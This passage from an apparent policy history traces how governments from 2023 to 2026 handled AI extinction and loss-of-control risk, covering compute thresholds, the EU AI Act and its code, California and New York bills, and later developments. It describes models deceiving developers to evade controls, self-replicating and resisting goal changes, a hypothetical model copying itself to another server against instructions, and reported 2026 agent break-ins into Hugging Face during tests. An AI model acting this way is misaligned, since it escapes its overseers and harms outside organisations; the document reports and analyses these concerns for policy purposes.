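Attention grew much faster than understanding. Blumenthal learned a good deal in ten weeks, but he had the advantage of chairing the hearings. The 2023 survey found local officials no more confident about making decisions on AI than the year before. Many congressional staff were also short of good advice. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, cites a 2016 survey in which 81% of senior aides called access to impartial expertise "very important" but only 24% were very satisfied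 with the access they had.

### Britain, from white paper to Bletchley

The British government published its long-delayed white paper on AI regulation on 29 March, when the pause letter was in the news. Ministers kept to their 2022 plan for existing regulators to apply five principles that had no legal force. The white paper mentioned existential risk from AGI as an example of an unlikely but severe danger that a central monitoring team should watch.

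Over the next few months Sunak took up the subject himself. In April the government promised £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models. In June he announced a world summit on AI safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. That spring Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI".

Sunak said on 26 October that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people need not lose sleep over it yet, and that Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. To improve that understanding, he announced a public AI Safety Institute that would test new models and study what they could do. The institute also addressed an earlier failure, since the government had promised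 in its 2021 strategy to monitor long-term risks and then reported nothing. But it had no power to make a company provide a model for testing.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. They acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, including through unintended problems of control. The declaration did not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and it created no binding duties. The governments also supported an international scientific report on the risks, which Bengio would lead. The next day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help to test new models before release.

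Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, gave a speech in London on the first day of the summit. She acknowledged dangers to humanity's existence, then asked about an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm: "is that not existential for him?" She was arguing about priorities, and her use of "existential" made the word less useful for anyone who meant extinction. Less than a week later, King Charles read out the British government's legislative programme for the coming year, which contained no bill on frontier AI.

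### Extinction in official speeches

On 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction in her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament. No Commission president had described the risk to the Parliament so plainly before. Six years earlier, its members had removed a reference to human survival from their resolution on robots. Von der Leyen proposed an international panel on AI like the one on climate change, and in the same passage offered European start-ups time on public supercomputers. She called the AI Act, which was still being negotiated, a blueprint for the world.

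António Guterres had raised the matter in July, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI. He told members that the technology's own creators were warning of potentially catastrophic and existential risks. Both he and von der Leyen relied on the standing of the people giving the warning and did not explain the argument for it.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Most of the order concerned how federal agencies should use and supervise AI, and Mace counted about 150 tasks for them. The order also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to require frontier developers to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a very large model, how they were protecting it from theft, and what their safety tests had found.

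The duty applied above 10^26 operations of training compute, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A comparison with GPT-3 gives an idea of the scale:

10^26 ÷ (3.14 × 10^23) ≈ 318

A developer would therefore have to use about 318 times GPT-3's compute to reach the general threshold. No publicly known model had done so by then, and outside researchers estimated that GPT-4 had used roughly a fifth of that amount. Officials wanted to be notified about the next generation of models without burdening developers of the current one.

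Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster at that threshold would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 29 days at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

The order also defined the models it was concerned with as those that might help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyber-attacks, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The last item put loss of control into an American rule that was binding on companies. But until the department set its own criteria, compute alone determined who had to report, so a company that noticed deceptive behaviour in a smaller model did not have to report it.

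At the December hearing, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, praised the attention to models that might help make biological or cyber weapons. He called the testing requirements minimal. He was more worried that too much concern with hypothetical harms would slow the government's use of AI.

### Who supplied the ideas

Several of the year's main proposals came from companies that the rules would cover. Altman proposed licences and a compute threshold to the Senate. In July seven companies gave the White House voluntary commitments on testing and security, which Blumenthal welcomed but called unspecific and unenforceable. Glenn (2023) reported in *The need for AGI regulation* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a joint safety body, the day after Blumenthal's second hearing.

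Developers understood the technology best, but a licence can also keep out competitors. Marcus warned the senators in May that heavy rules might drive out all but the big companies, and Altman agreed that small firms and open-source projects needed room to operate. Ng went further in October, accusing large companies of stirring up fear of extinction to hold back open-source rivals. His accusation is hard to apply to Hinton, who had given up a job at one of those companies.

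Charities and institutes concerned with existential risk were the other main source. The Future of Life Institute submitted a memorandum for the May hearing, and in July its director Anthony Aguirre offered Congress five principles for oversight (Aguirre (2023), in *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI*). Glenn's Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, says it sent the subcommittee two rounds of background material on AGI. But many other groups were also competing for legislators' attention. The institute's memorandum is three pages long in the May record, compared with well over a thousand for a report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for rights and fairness in AI.

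Money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had paid for Georgetown's centre on security and technology, attracted the most criticism. In October Brendan Bordelon of *Politico* reported that the foundation was funding fellows in congressional offices and federal departments through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. In December he reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from the foundation that year, had helped to shape the executive order's reporting rules. Critics told him that the network was steering Washington towards remote dangers and towards licences that suited the leading companies. One of those companies, OpenAI, had received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017. Horizon replied that its fellows worked for their host offices and did not follow a Horizon agenda.

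Bordelon also found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were paying for AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Congress has cut its staff over several decades, as the Brennan Center describes, so outsiders of all kinds fill the gap. The critics were right that the public should know who pays these advisers. There is less evidence that the fellows changed what Congress did, since it passed no law on extinction, licences or large training runs that year. The best example of influence is RAND's part in the executive order, but even an official interested only in cyber-attacks would have reason to want the order's reporting duty.

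### Why 2023 and not earlier

Legislators turned to AI because there was now a product that people could use. Hawley said in May that the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". The senators' examples at the hearing came from their own or their staff's use of a chatbot, such as asking for a song in the style of Garth Brooks or directions to a polling station. But using ChatGPT does not by itself suggest a risk of extinction. Between December and March, members who had tried it worried about jobs, deepfakes and their own ignorance.

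The signatories did more than ChatGPT to draw legislators' attention to extinction. Hawking and Musk had given the same warning in 2014, and governments had mostly ignored it. In 2016 the main scientific society for AI told the White House that most researchers were sceptical. In 2023 the warning came from two of the three scientists who had shared the Turing Award for deep learning, and from the heads of the companies selling AI. This weakened the best-supported excuse for inaction, that experts thought the danger remote, although LeCun and Ng still did. ChatGPT's release and the signatories' warning came within six months of each other, and nobody can fully separate their effects, because the signatories would have had a smaller audience without ChatGPT.

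Governments acted on AI in 2023 although no AI system had caused a catastrophe. This also counts against the view that they needed a disaster first, at least for speeches, summits and executive action.

Governments' next steps depended most on solutions prepared in advance. US officials had already used measures of computing power to control chip exports, and the president had powers under the Defense Production Act. Sunak could fund an institute and host a summit without asking Parliament for new powers. The Senate had much less prepared. Kennedy had to ask Altman to send him a list of safety tests, and Altman offered to recommend people who could run the agency.

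## What was enacted and what was rejected, late 2023 to 2025

From late 2023, several legislatures tried to turn that year's warnings into law, and companies that had previously found little to oppose now had specific clauses to oppose. Nearly all proposals to license frontier models, require developers to keep an off switch, or ban the release of dangerous models failed. The duties that were enacted were mostly to assess the most serious risks and to write and publish a plan for dealing with them.

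### The last quarrel over the AI Act

The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. Members had added an article on "foundation models", large models trained on broad data for many uses. Before selling one, a provider would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and enter the model in an EU database. The model would also have had to reach an appropriate level of "corrigibility", which existential risk researchers use to mean that a system does not resist correction. Members did not define the word, and they applied the duties to foundation models of every size.

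In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for such models. They wanted the law to cover uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Developers would sign codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing what their models could do, with no penalties at first. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had made much the same case to the Commission in 2022, but now there were European companies to protect. France had Mistral, a start-up founded that spring, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, President Macron's former digital minister, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes member states' negotiators as reluctant from the start to put duties on frontier developers.

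The two sides settled on the night of 8 December. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have light duties on documentation and copyright, and only providers of the most capable models would have to deal with systemic risk. Providers can show compliance through a code of practice, an idea kept from the joint paper. But the duties themselves are binding, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Macron complained a few days later that Europe was regulating things it would no longer produce.

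The final rules cover far fewer models than Parliament's article would have, but they are probably more useful against a catastrophe. Legislators can ask more of a few very large developers than of everyone who trains a foundation model. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

### Which models cross the line

A model falls into the top tier if it has "high-impact capabilities". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the top tier, and can change the threshold as the technology develops.

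Dividing the threshold by GPT-3's training compute, about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula of six operations per parameter per token, gives:

10^25 ÷ (3.15 × 10^23) ≈ 32

GPT-3 was trained with about a thirtieth of the threshold compute. To reach the threshold with the same number of parameters, OpenAI would have had to train it on about 9.5 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Google's PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, which was still only a quarter of the threshold. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 used about twice the threshold, so in practice legislators drew the line between GPT-4 and publicly known earlier models. President Biden's executive order had set a threshold ten times higher.

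GPT-3's provider would still have some duties. The European Commission treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, and GPT-3's took about three times that. The provider would have to document the model and give customers the information they need to comply with the Act. Under the 2021 proposal, the recruitment start-up that bought access to such a model was responsible for something it could not inspect. It would now have a right to some information about the model.

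Providers in the top tier must also evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find its weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and tampering. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, systemic risks include those that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, which can be before training ends. Under the ministers' text of December 2022, OpenAI could have tested GPT-4 for months without telling any European authority. A company that never intends to sell a model in Europe may still be able to test it for months without telling them.

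The Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, defines systemic risk partly by harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It does not mention extinction. In the preamble, which courts and regulators use to interpret the binding articles, the European Commission's *Recital 110* lists the risks legislators had in mind. These include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", models that copy themselves or train other models, help with biological or nuclear weapons, bias, and disinformation. The largest harm the recital describes is a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", an entire field of activity or an entire community. Seven years after Parliament removed human survival from its resolution on robots, the preamble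 of a binding law included loss of control, in more technical language and on a smaller scale.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of the code, and published the final version on 10 July 2025. According to CSET, Georgetown's research centre on security and technology, the safety chapter says companies must always assess four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible sources. The four risks appear in an appendix, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy group, separate from the longer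 list of harms to rights, safety and democracy that providers should also consider.

In 2019 the Commission's expert group on ethics cut its passage on self-improving AI to a few vague sentences. The code, by contrast, emphasised this kind of risk over infringements of fundamental rights. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts listed such infringements among the core risks, but the third draft moved them to a second group that a provider has to address only if it finds them. The drafters reasoned that this harm usually depends on how other firms use a model, so those firms should be responsible for it. This is a sensible division of labour, because only the developer can find out before release whether a model resists correction.

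Each company that signs must write a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, sets out its contents. The company describes levels of risk, decides which are acceptable, and specifies the safeguards needed at each level. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached, and explain why. In 2016 the White House had left such forecasts to voluntary briefings. Before selling a model, the company must fully assess it, and if it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

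The weak point is that the company itself decides what is acceptable. Signatories are supposed to bring in outside evaluators, but CSIS notes that a company can skip this if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it cannot find qualified experts. Industry objected that even this requirement went beyond the Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

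In a statement published with the code, the experts who led the work on the safety chapter doubted that the Commission was ready to supervise it. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, and warned that the compute threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. They wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Officials there had too little time to keep up with frontier models, and the experts found that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the office.

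OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties, but has to find another way to show that it does.

### California's vetoed bill

California came closer than Brussels to a law that could have stopped a model's release. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both chambers passed it in August. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, and large modified versions of them. Before training, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". From 2026 an outside auditor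 would have checked the developer's compliance every year. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who might be training such a model.

The bill divided both the industry and the experts. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic said, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Critics' best argument was that developers who publish their models for anyone to download cannot foresee every change others will make, and might stop publishing if courts could hold them responsible for those changes. Supporters answered that these developers have more reason to check a model before publishing it, because they cannot recall it afterward.

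Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that California's bill focused on hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. She and seven other California Democrats in Congress, including Ro Khanna, then asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. The year before, Khanna had blamed slow regulation on his colleagues' technological illiteracy. By 2024 a legislator could understand the technology and still oppose a bill on catastrophic risk, and in this case present harms were used as an argument against one.

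Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on more evidence and commissioned a report from academic experts.

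His objection about size is hard to reconcile with his decision a year later to sign SB 53, also by Wiener. SB 53 has the same compute threshold but reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues, so it leaves out more developers than the bill he had rejected. It differs from that bill in requiring less of the developers it covers.

### What California and New York kept

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. New York's legislature had passed the stricter Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it to follow California's law, and they passed the changes early in 2026.

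| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training compute | Over 10^26 FLOP; main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As passed: similar to SB 1047, plus cheaper models copied from large ones. Final: as SB 53 |
| Catastrophe | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from weapons, cyber-attacks or crimes by a model; comparable grave harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | As passed: at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Final: as SB 53 |
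| Main duties | Safety plan, full shutdown, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | As passed: safety plan, no release at unreasonable risk. Final: publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | As passed: $10 million, then $30 million. Final: $1 million, then $3 million |

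Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost the $100 million minimum to train could have been fined $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York's legislators first chose the same amounts. The final penalties in both states are a tenth of that or less. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is $600 million, while California's is $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine will hardly deter such a company, though an official finding that it broke its published promises might do more.

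Unlike SB 1047, the smaller laws name loss of control. SB 53 lists a model evading the control of its developer or user among the causes of a catastrophe. It also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which is more than the EU Act clearly requires for a model that never goes on sale.

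No version treats extinction as a separate category. An incident that kills 51 people and one that kills everybody are both above the threshold, although fines could only be imposed after the first. Legislators seem to have chosen numbers a court could apply. They could write such a law without agreeing on whether AI might end humanity, and a company that did not expect it to would mainly face some extra paperwork.

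CSIS compared later bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan and found that none kept the requirement to be able to shut a model down. According to CSIS, mandatory outside audits were added to SB 53 during drafting and later removed, and legislators cut them from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. CSIS also reports that experts thought even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome.

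Few developers are involved. CSIS found that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI had estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP for only three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP for about fifteen. The real numbers are probably higher, since companies often publish too little for anyone to make an estimate.

Industry influence explains little of the neglect before 2023, but the evidence for it is much stronger in this period. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate to introduce licensing. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI co-founder who testified in 2016, were among the backers of a new political fund with more than $100 million. Its first declared target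 was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly and was running for Congress. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and CSIS notes that the largest developers were already doing much of what the new laws required.

### Congress proposes and postpones

In April 2024 Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King published a framework for federal oversight of the largest models. It would have required developers using more than 10^26 FLOP to notify the government before training and get a licence before release. The senators left open whether a new agency, an existing one or a coordinating body should oversee the models. The framework covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, so it would have addressed a model escaping human control only if that led to one of these.

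A month later Chuck Schumer and three colleagues published the road map that came out of his private forums. They called for $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI, the figure the National Security Commission on AI had proposed in 2021, and left legislation to the regular committees. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* found only one mention of existential risks in the road map and its accompanying material. It was a note that some participants in one forum were quite concerned about severe harm while others were more optimistic. The senators were slightly more interested than that count suggests, since they also encouraged committees to define AGI, assess how likely and how dangerous it was, and develop a policy on that basis. The White House had given itself a similar task in 2016.

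One reason for the silence, according to Roll Call, was that part of the industry thought the fears overblown. IBM's Christina Montgomery had told one of Schumer's forums that she did not consider AI an existential risk, and the company urged Congress to rely on lawsuits instead of licences. IBM and its subsidiaries had spent $5.6 million the year before lobbying Congress on AI and other subjects. But supporters of regulation were unsure what to ask for. Ted Lieu, who had signed the statement on extinction, told Roll Call that he and his colleagues were "still gathering data" on how to stop AI from helping people make weapons.

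Lieu proposed requiring a human in every decision to launch nuclear weapons. Congress put a milder version into that December's defence law, a statement that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's orders. In June, Romney doubted that his own framework would become law that year, because Congress moved "as slow as molasses". He and his colleagues introduced it as a bill on 19 December. It lapsed two weeks later, when the session ended and Romney retired.

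Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised before the November 2024 election. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports on large training runs. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it, so the United States again had no federal duty to report frontier training.

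House Republicans then put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into their main budget bill, which passed the House by one vote in May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, later admitted that she had not known the ban was in it. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

The vote is weak evidence of legislators' views on extinction risk. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who moved the amendment, was chiefly concerned about children online and musicians whose voices AI could copy, and Republican governors had objected to losing power to Washington. Still, these objections helped people who feared superintelligence, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act might not have survived in any form if the ban had passed. In December, President Trump issued an order that, according to CSIS, created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

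The most direct federal proposal on loss of control came from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced on 29 September 2025, would bar developers from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Blumenthal, who in May 2023 had taken a sentence about extinction to be about jobs, was now sponsoring a bill that listed ways a model might subvert oversight. The bill was still in committee at the end of the year.

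Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found loss of control in SB 53, in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and in the EU's code, but the three texts treat it differently. Suppose a model copies itself to another server against its instructions, and an engineer deletes the copy within the hour. Under the senators' bill this would probably be a loss-of-control scenario, because the definition includes a system that acts contrary to its operators' instructions. Under the code it would be a warning sign to assess. Under SB 53 it would approach the definition of a catastrophic risk only if such behaviour could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Apollo Research, the safety research group where Stix works, complains that policy-makers have to act without a shared understanding of the term. Apollo has an interest in the subject because it sells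 evaluations of this kind of behaviour, but the differences between the three texts support its complaint.

### Britain, South Korea and China

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report on large language models, in which it examined existential risk closely and decided against giving it priority. The committee thought it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within ten. It wanted ministers to monitor the risks and introduce mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, but criticised the government for drifting towards a narrow view of AI safety at the expense of opportunities and nearer dangers. It gave reasons and a timeframe for its judgement, whereas the Lords committee of 2018 had set superintelligence aside in a sentence. But the 2024 committee's confidence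 about the ten-year period was hard to justify when experts differed so widely.

Labour won the general election that July on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech two weeks later repeated the intention but did not list a bill, and the government had not introduced one by the end of 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, described the danger more bluntly than most ministers anywhere. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, he said that losing control of advanced AI, particularly AGI, "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". There he also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute continued to study loss of control. The House of Lords Library cites its finding in December 2025 that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human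 control were improving. The Library also notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, this will become a significant risk.

South Korea passed a general AI law while Britain was still considering one. On 26 December 2024, during a political crisis over the president's brief declaration of martial law, the National Assembly approved the AI Basic Act with 260 of 264 votes. Developers of models above a compute threshold, which the government set at 10^26 FLOP, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and set up a system to deal with safety incidents. Most of the Act promotes the industry or regulates "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Its near-unanimous passage suggests that a light duty on frontier models need not be controversial when it is part of a law that parties want for other reasons.

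In China, loss of control again appeared mainly in texts without legal force. In September 2024, a national cybersecurity standards committee warned in its AI Safety Governance Framework that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The committee said more about catastrophic misuse and loss of control in a second version a year later. The binding rules in force since August 2023 for companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public mostly concern content, personal data and public order. President Xi did agree with President Biden in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

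### The turn to competition in Paris

The second world summit on AI, held in Seoul in May 2024, had the same subject as the first. Leading companies promised to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. CSIS counts 20 signatories and describes the commitments as light. It also cites an outside group that graded how well the companies kept the commitments, giving Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

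France hosted the third summit, which it called the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, who had quoted the warning about extinction to the European Parliament seventeen months earlier, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for Europe. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (quoted in a footnote to *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). He also warned European governments against excessive regulation. About sixty countries, including China but not the United States or Britain, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained little about catastrophic risk.

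Since Bletchley, a new American administration had taken office that treated safety rules as an obstacle to beating China. Three weeks before the summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones at a much lower reported training cost, which made the race look tighter. European leaders had spent the autumn discussing Mario Draghi's report on the continent's weak growth. The evidence of danger had not weakened. Bengio's international scientific report, commissioned at Bletchley, had come out less than two weeks before the summit and discussed loss of control at length.

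Competition had been the usual issue frame for AI before 2023, and its return pushed extinction off summit agendas, but legal drafts continued to address it. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream continued after the political stream had changed direction. The EU's code, SB 53 and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill all date from after the Paris summit. By then specialists had text, thresholds and some agreement on methods, and CSIS observes that many of the same people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the work on the EU's code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and the report that Newsom commissioned after his veto.

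### What British lawmakers knew in 2025

The fullest account of what ordinary legislators understood in these years comes from Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, which campaigns for governments to license frontier AI and prevent superintelligence. Between late 2024 and May 2025 she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians. Roughly a third were from the House of Commons, a third from the House of Lords, and a third from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT.

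Most of their staff knew little more and had no time to learn. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. One staff member told her ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian was confident a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous, because "that is what boards are for". Some people assumed a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its makers.

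In a comment on the online forum LessWrong, where she posts as leticiagarcia (2025), she adds that she sometimes met the belief that if an AI system behaves in a certain way, an engineer must have programmed it to. To anyone who believes this, loss of control makes little sense, because the engineer could just change the line of code. She responded by explaining that AI is "grown, not built", since its behaviour comes from training. Some legislators still misunderstood this basic fact about deep learning more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

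Of the lawmakers she met, one in three publicly backed ControlAI's campaign, which describes AI as an extinction risk and calls for regulation of the most powerful systems. She had been told at the outset that lawmakers would never sign such strong wording. Their support is evidence that the subject was not simply too embarrassing for politicians, at least once Nobel laureates and company heads had signed a warning about it. She opened with the list of people who signed the 2023 statement because she thought a policy adviser could not make the claim convincingly on her own authority. It is impossible to tell how far the lawmakers she persuaded understood the argument and how far they trusted the signatories.

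This is an advocacy source, which García Martínez wrote partly to encourage others to do the same work. She did not test anyone's knowledge, and her percentages are impressions. The people who accepted a meeting about AI risk were probably more interested than their colleagues, so overall familiarity would be even lower than she reports, and support would be lower too. Her main finding does, however, agree with the YouGov poll of MPs from May 2023.

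### How AI policy became partisan

Jacobson and her co-authors asked why American politicians of both parties had at first cooperated on AI, and what was ending that cooperation. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. They also followed four laws through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

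The parties hardly differed on general questions. About 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. But they split over methods. Formal government regulation appealed to 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans, and the share willing to build up the government's expertise in AI was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans. Legislators of both parties could support some duty to disclose, but they disagreed over stronger measures and over subjects that already divided the parties, such as racial bias.

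In Idaho, a Republican proposed requiring that software used to predict which defendants were safe to release before trial be free of bias. After colleagues denied that there was any racial bias to remove, he dropped that requirement but kept one that the software be open to public inspection, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. The trade association for bail insurers had helped draft the bill because the software threatened their business. In Illinois, legislators of both parties agreed in 2019 that employers should tell applicants about the use of AI in video interviews, but two years later some Republicans opposed making employers report applicants' race. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that early agreement on light rules was partly a "pseudo-consensus", in which one party saw the rules as a first step toward more regulation and the other saw them as a way to avoid it.

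The study is limited evidence about frontier AI because its data end in 2022, nobody from California or Texas answered the survey, and it did not ask about extinction. Still, its account of what makes a rule acceptable fits the legislation that followed. SB 53 requires developers to provide documents, as the Illinois law required employers to provide a notice, while SB 1047 would have required developers to accept a government's judgement on whether they could release a product.

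Party affiliation was a poor predictor of votes on catastrophic risk up to the end of 2025. A Democratic governor vetoed a Democrat's bill after Democrats in Congress urged him to, the Republican senator Hawley worked with the Democratic senator Blumenthal, and all but one senator voted to let states keep their AI laws. In Britain, García Martínez found that a lawmaker's background mattered more than party. The clearest partisan divide was between President Biden, who required reports on large training runs, and President Trump, who cancelled the requirement within hours of taking office.

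## 2026: bills on superintelligence and the rules in force

Loss of control became a routine subject of legislative work in Washington in 2026. By September dozens of members of Congress were promoting proposals to regulate AI models, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a *Wall Street Journal* story in the *Hindustan Times*. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December, and American companies were still regulated mainly by the European Union and a few states.

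### The break-in and the resignation

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the break-in happened during an internal test of hacking ability that involved an unreleased model. Hundreds of agents coordinated the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests.

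In early September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower AI development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him.

Members of both parties reacted to Coxon within days. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Josh Hawley told Altman that his Senate subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack and sent him 16 questions. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, invited senators to a closed briefing with Geoffrey Hinton and others. Ro Khanna called for a federal AI regulator and backed "kill switches" for dangerous systems. Two years earlier he had asked Governor Newsom to veto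 SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a kill switch.

### A focusing event for bills already written

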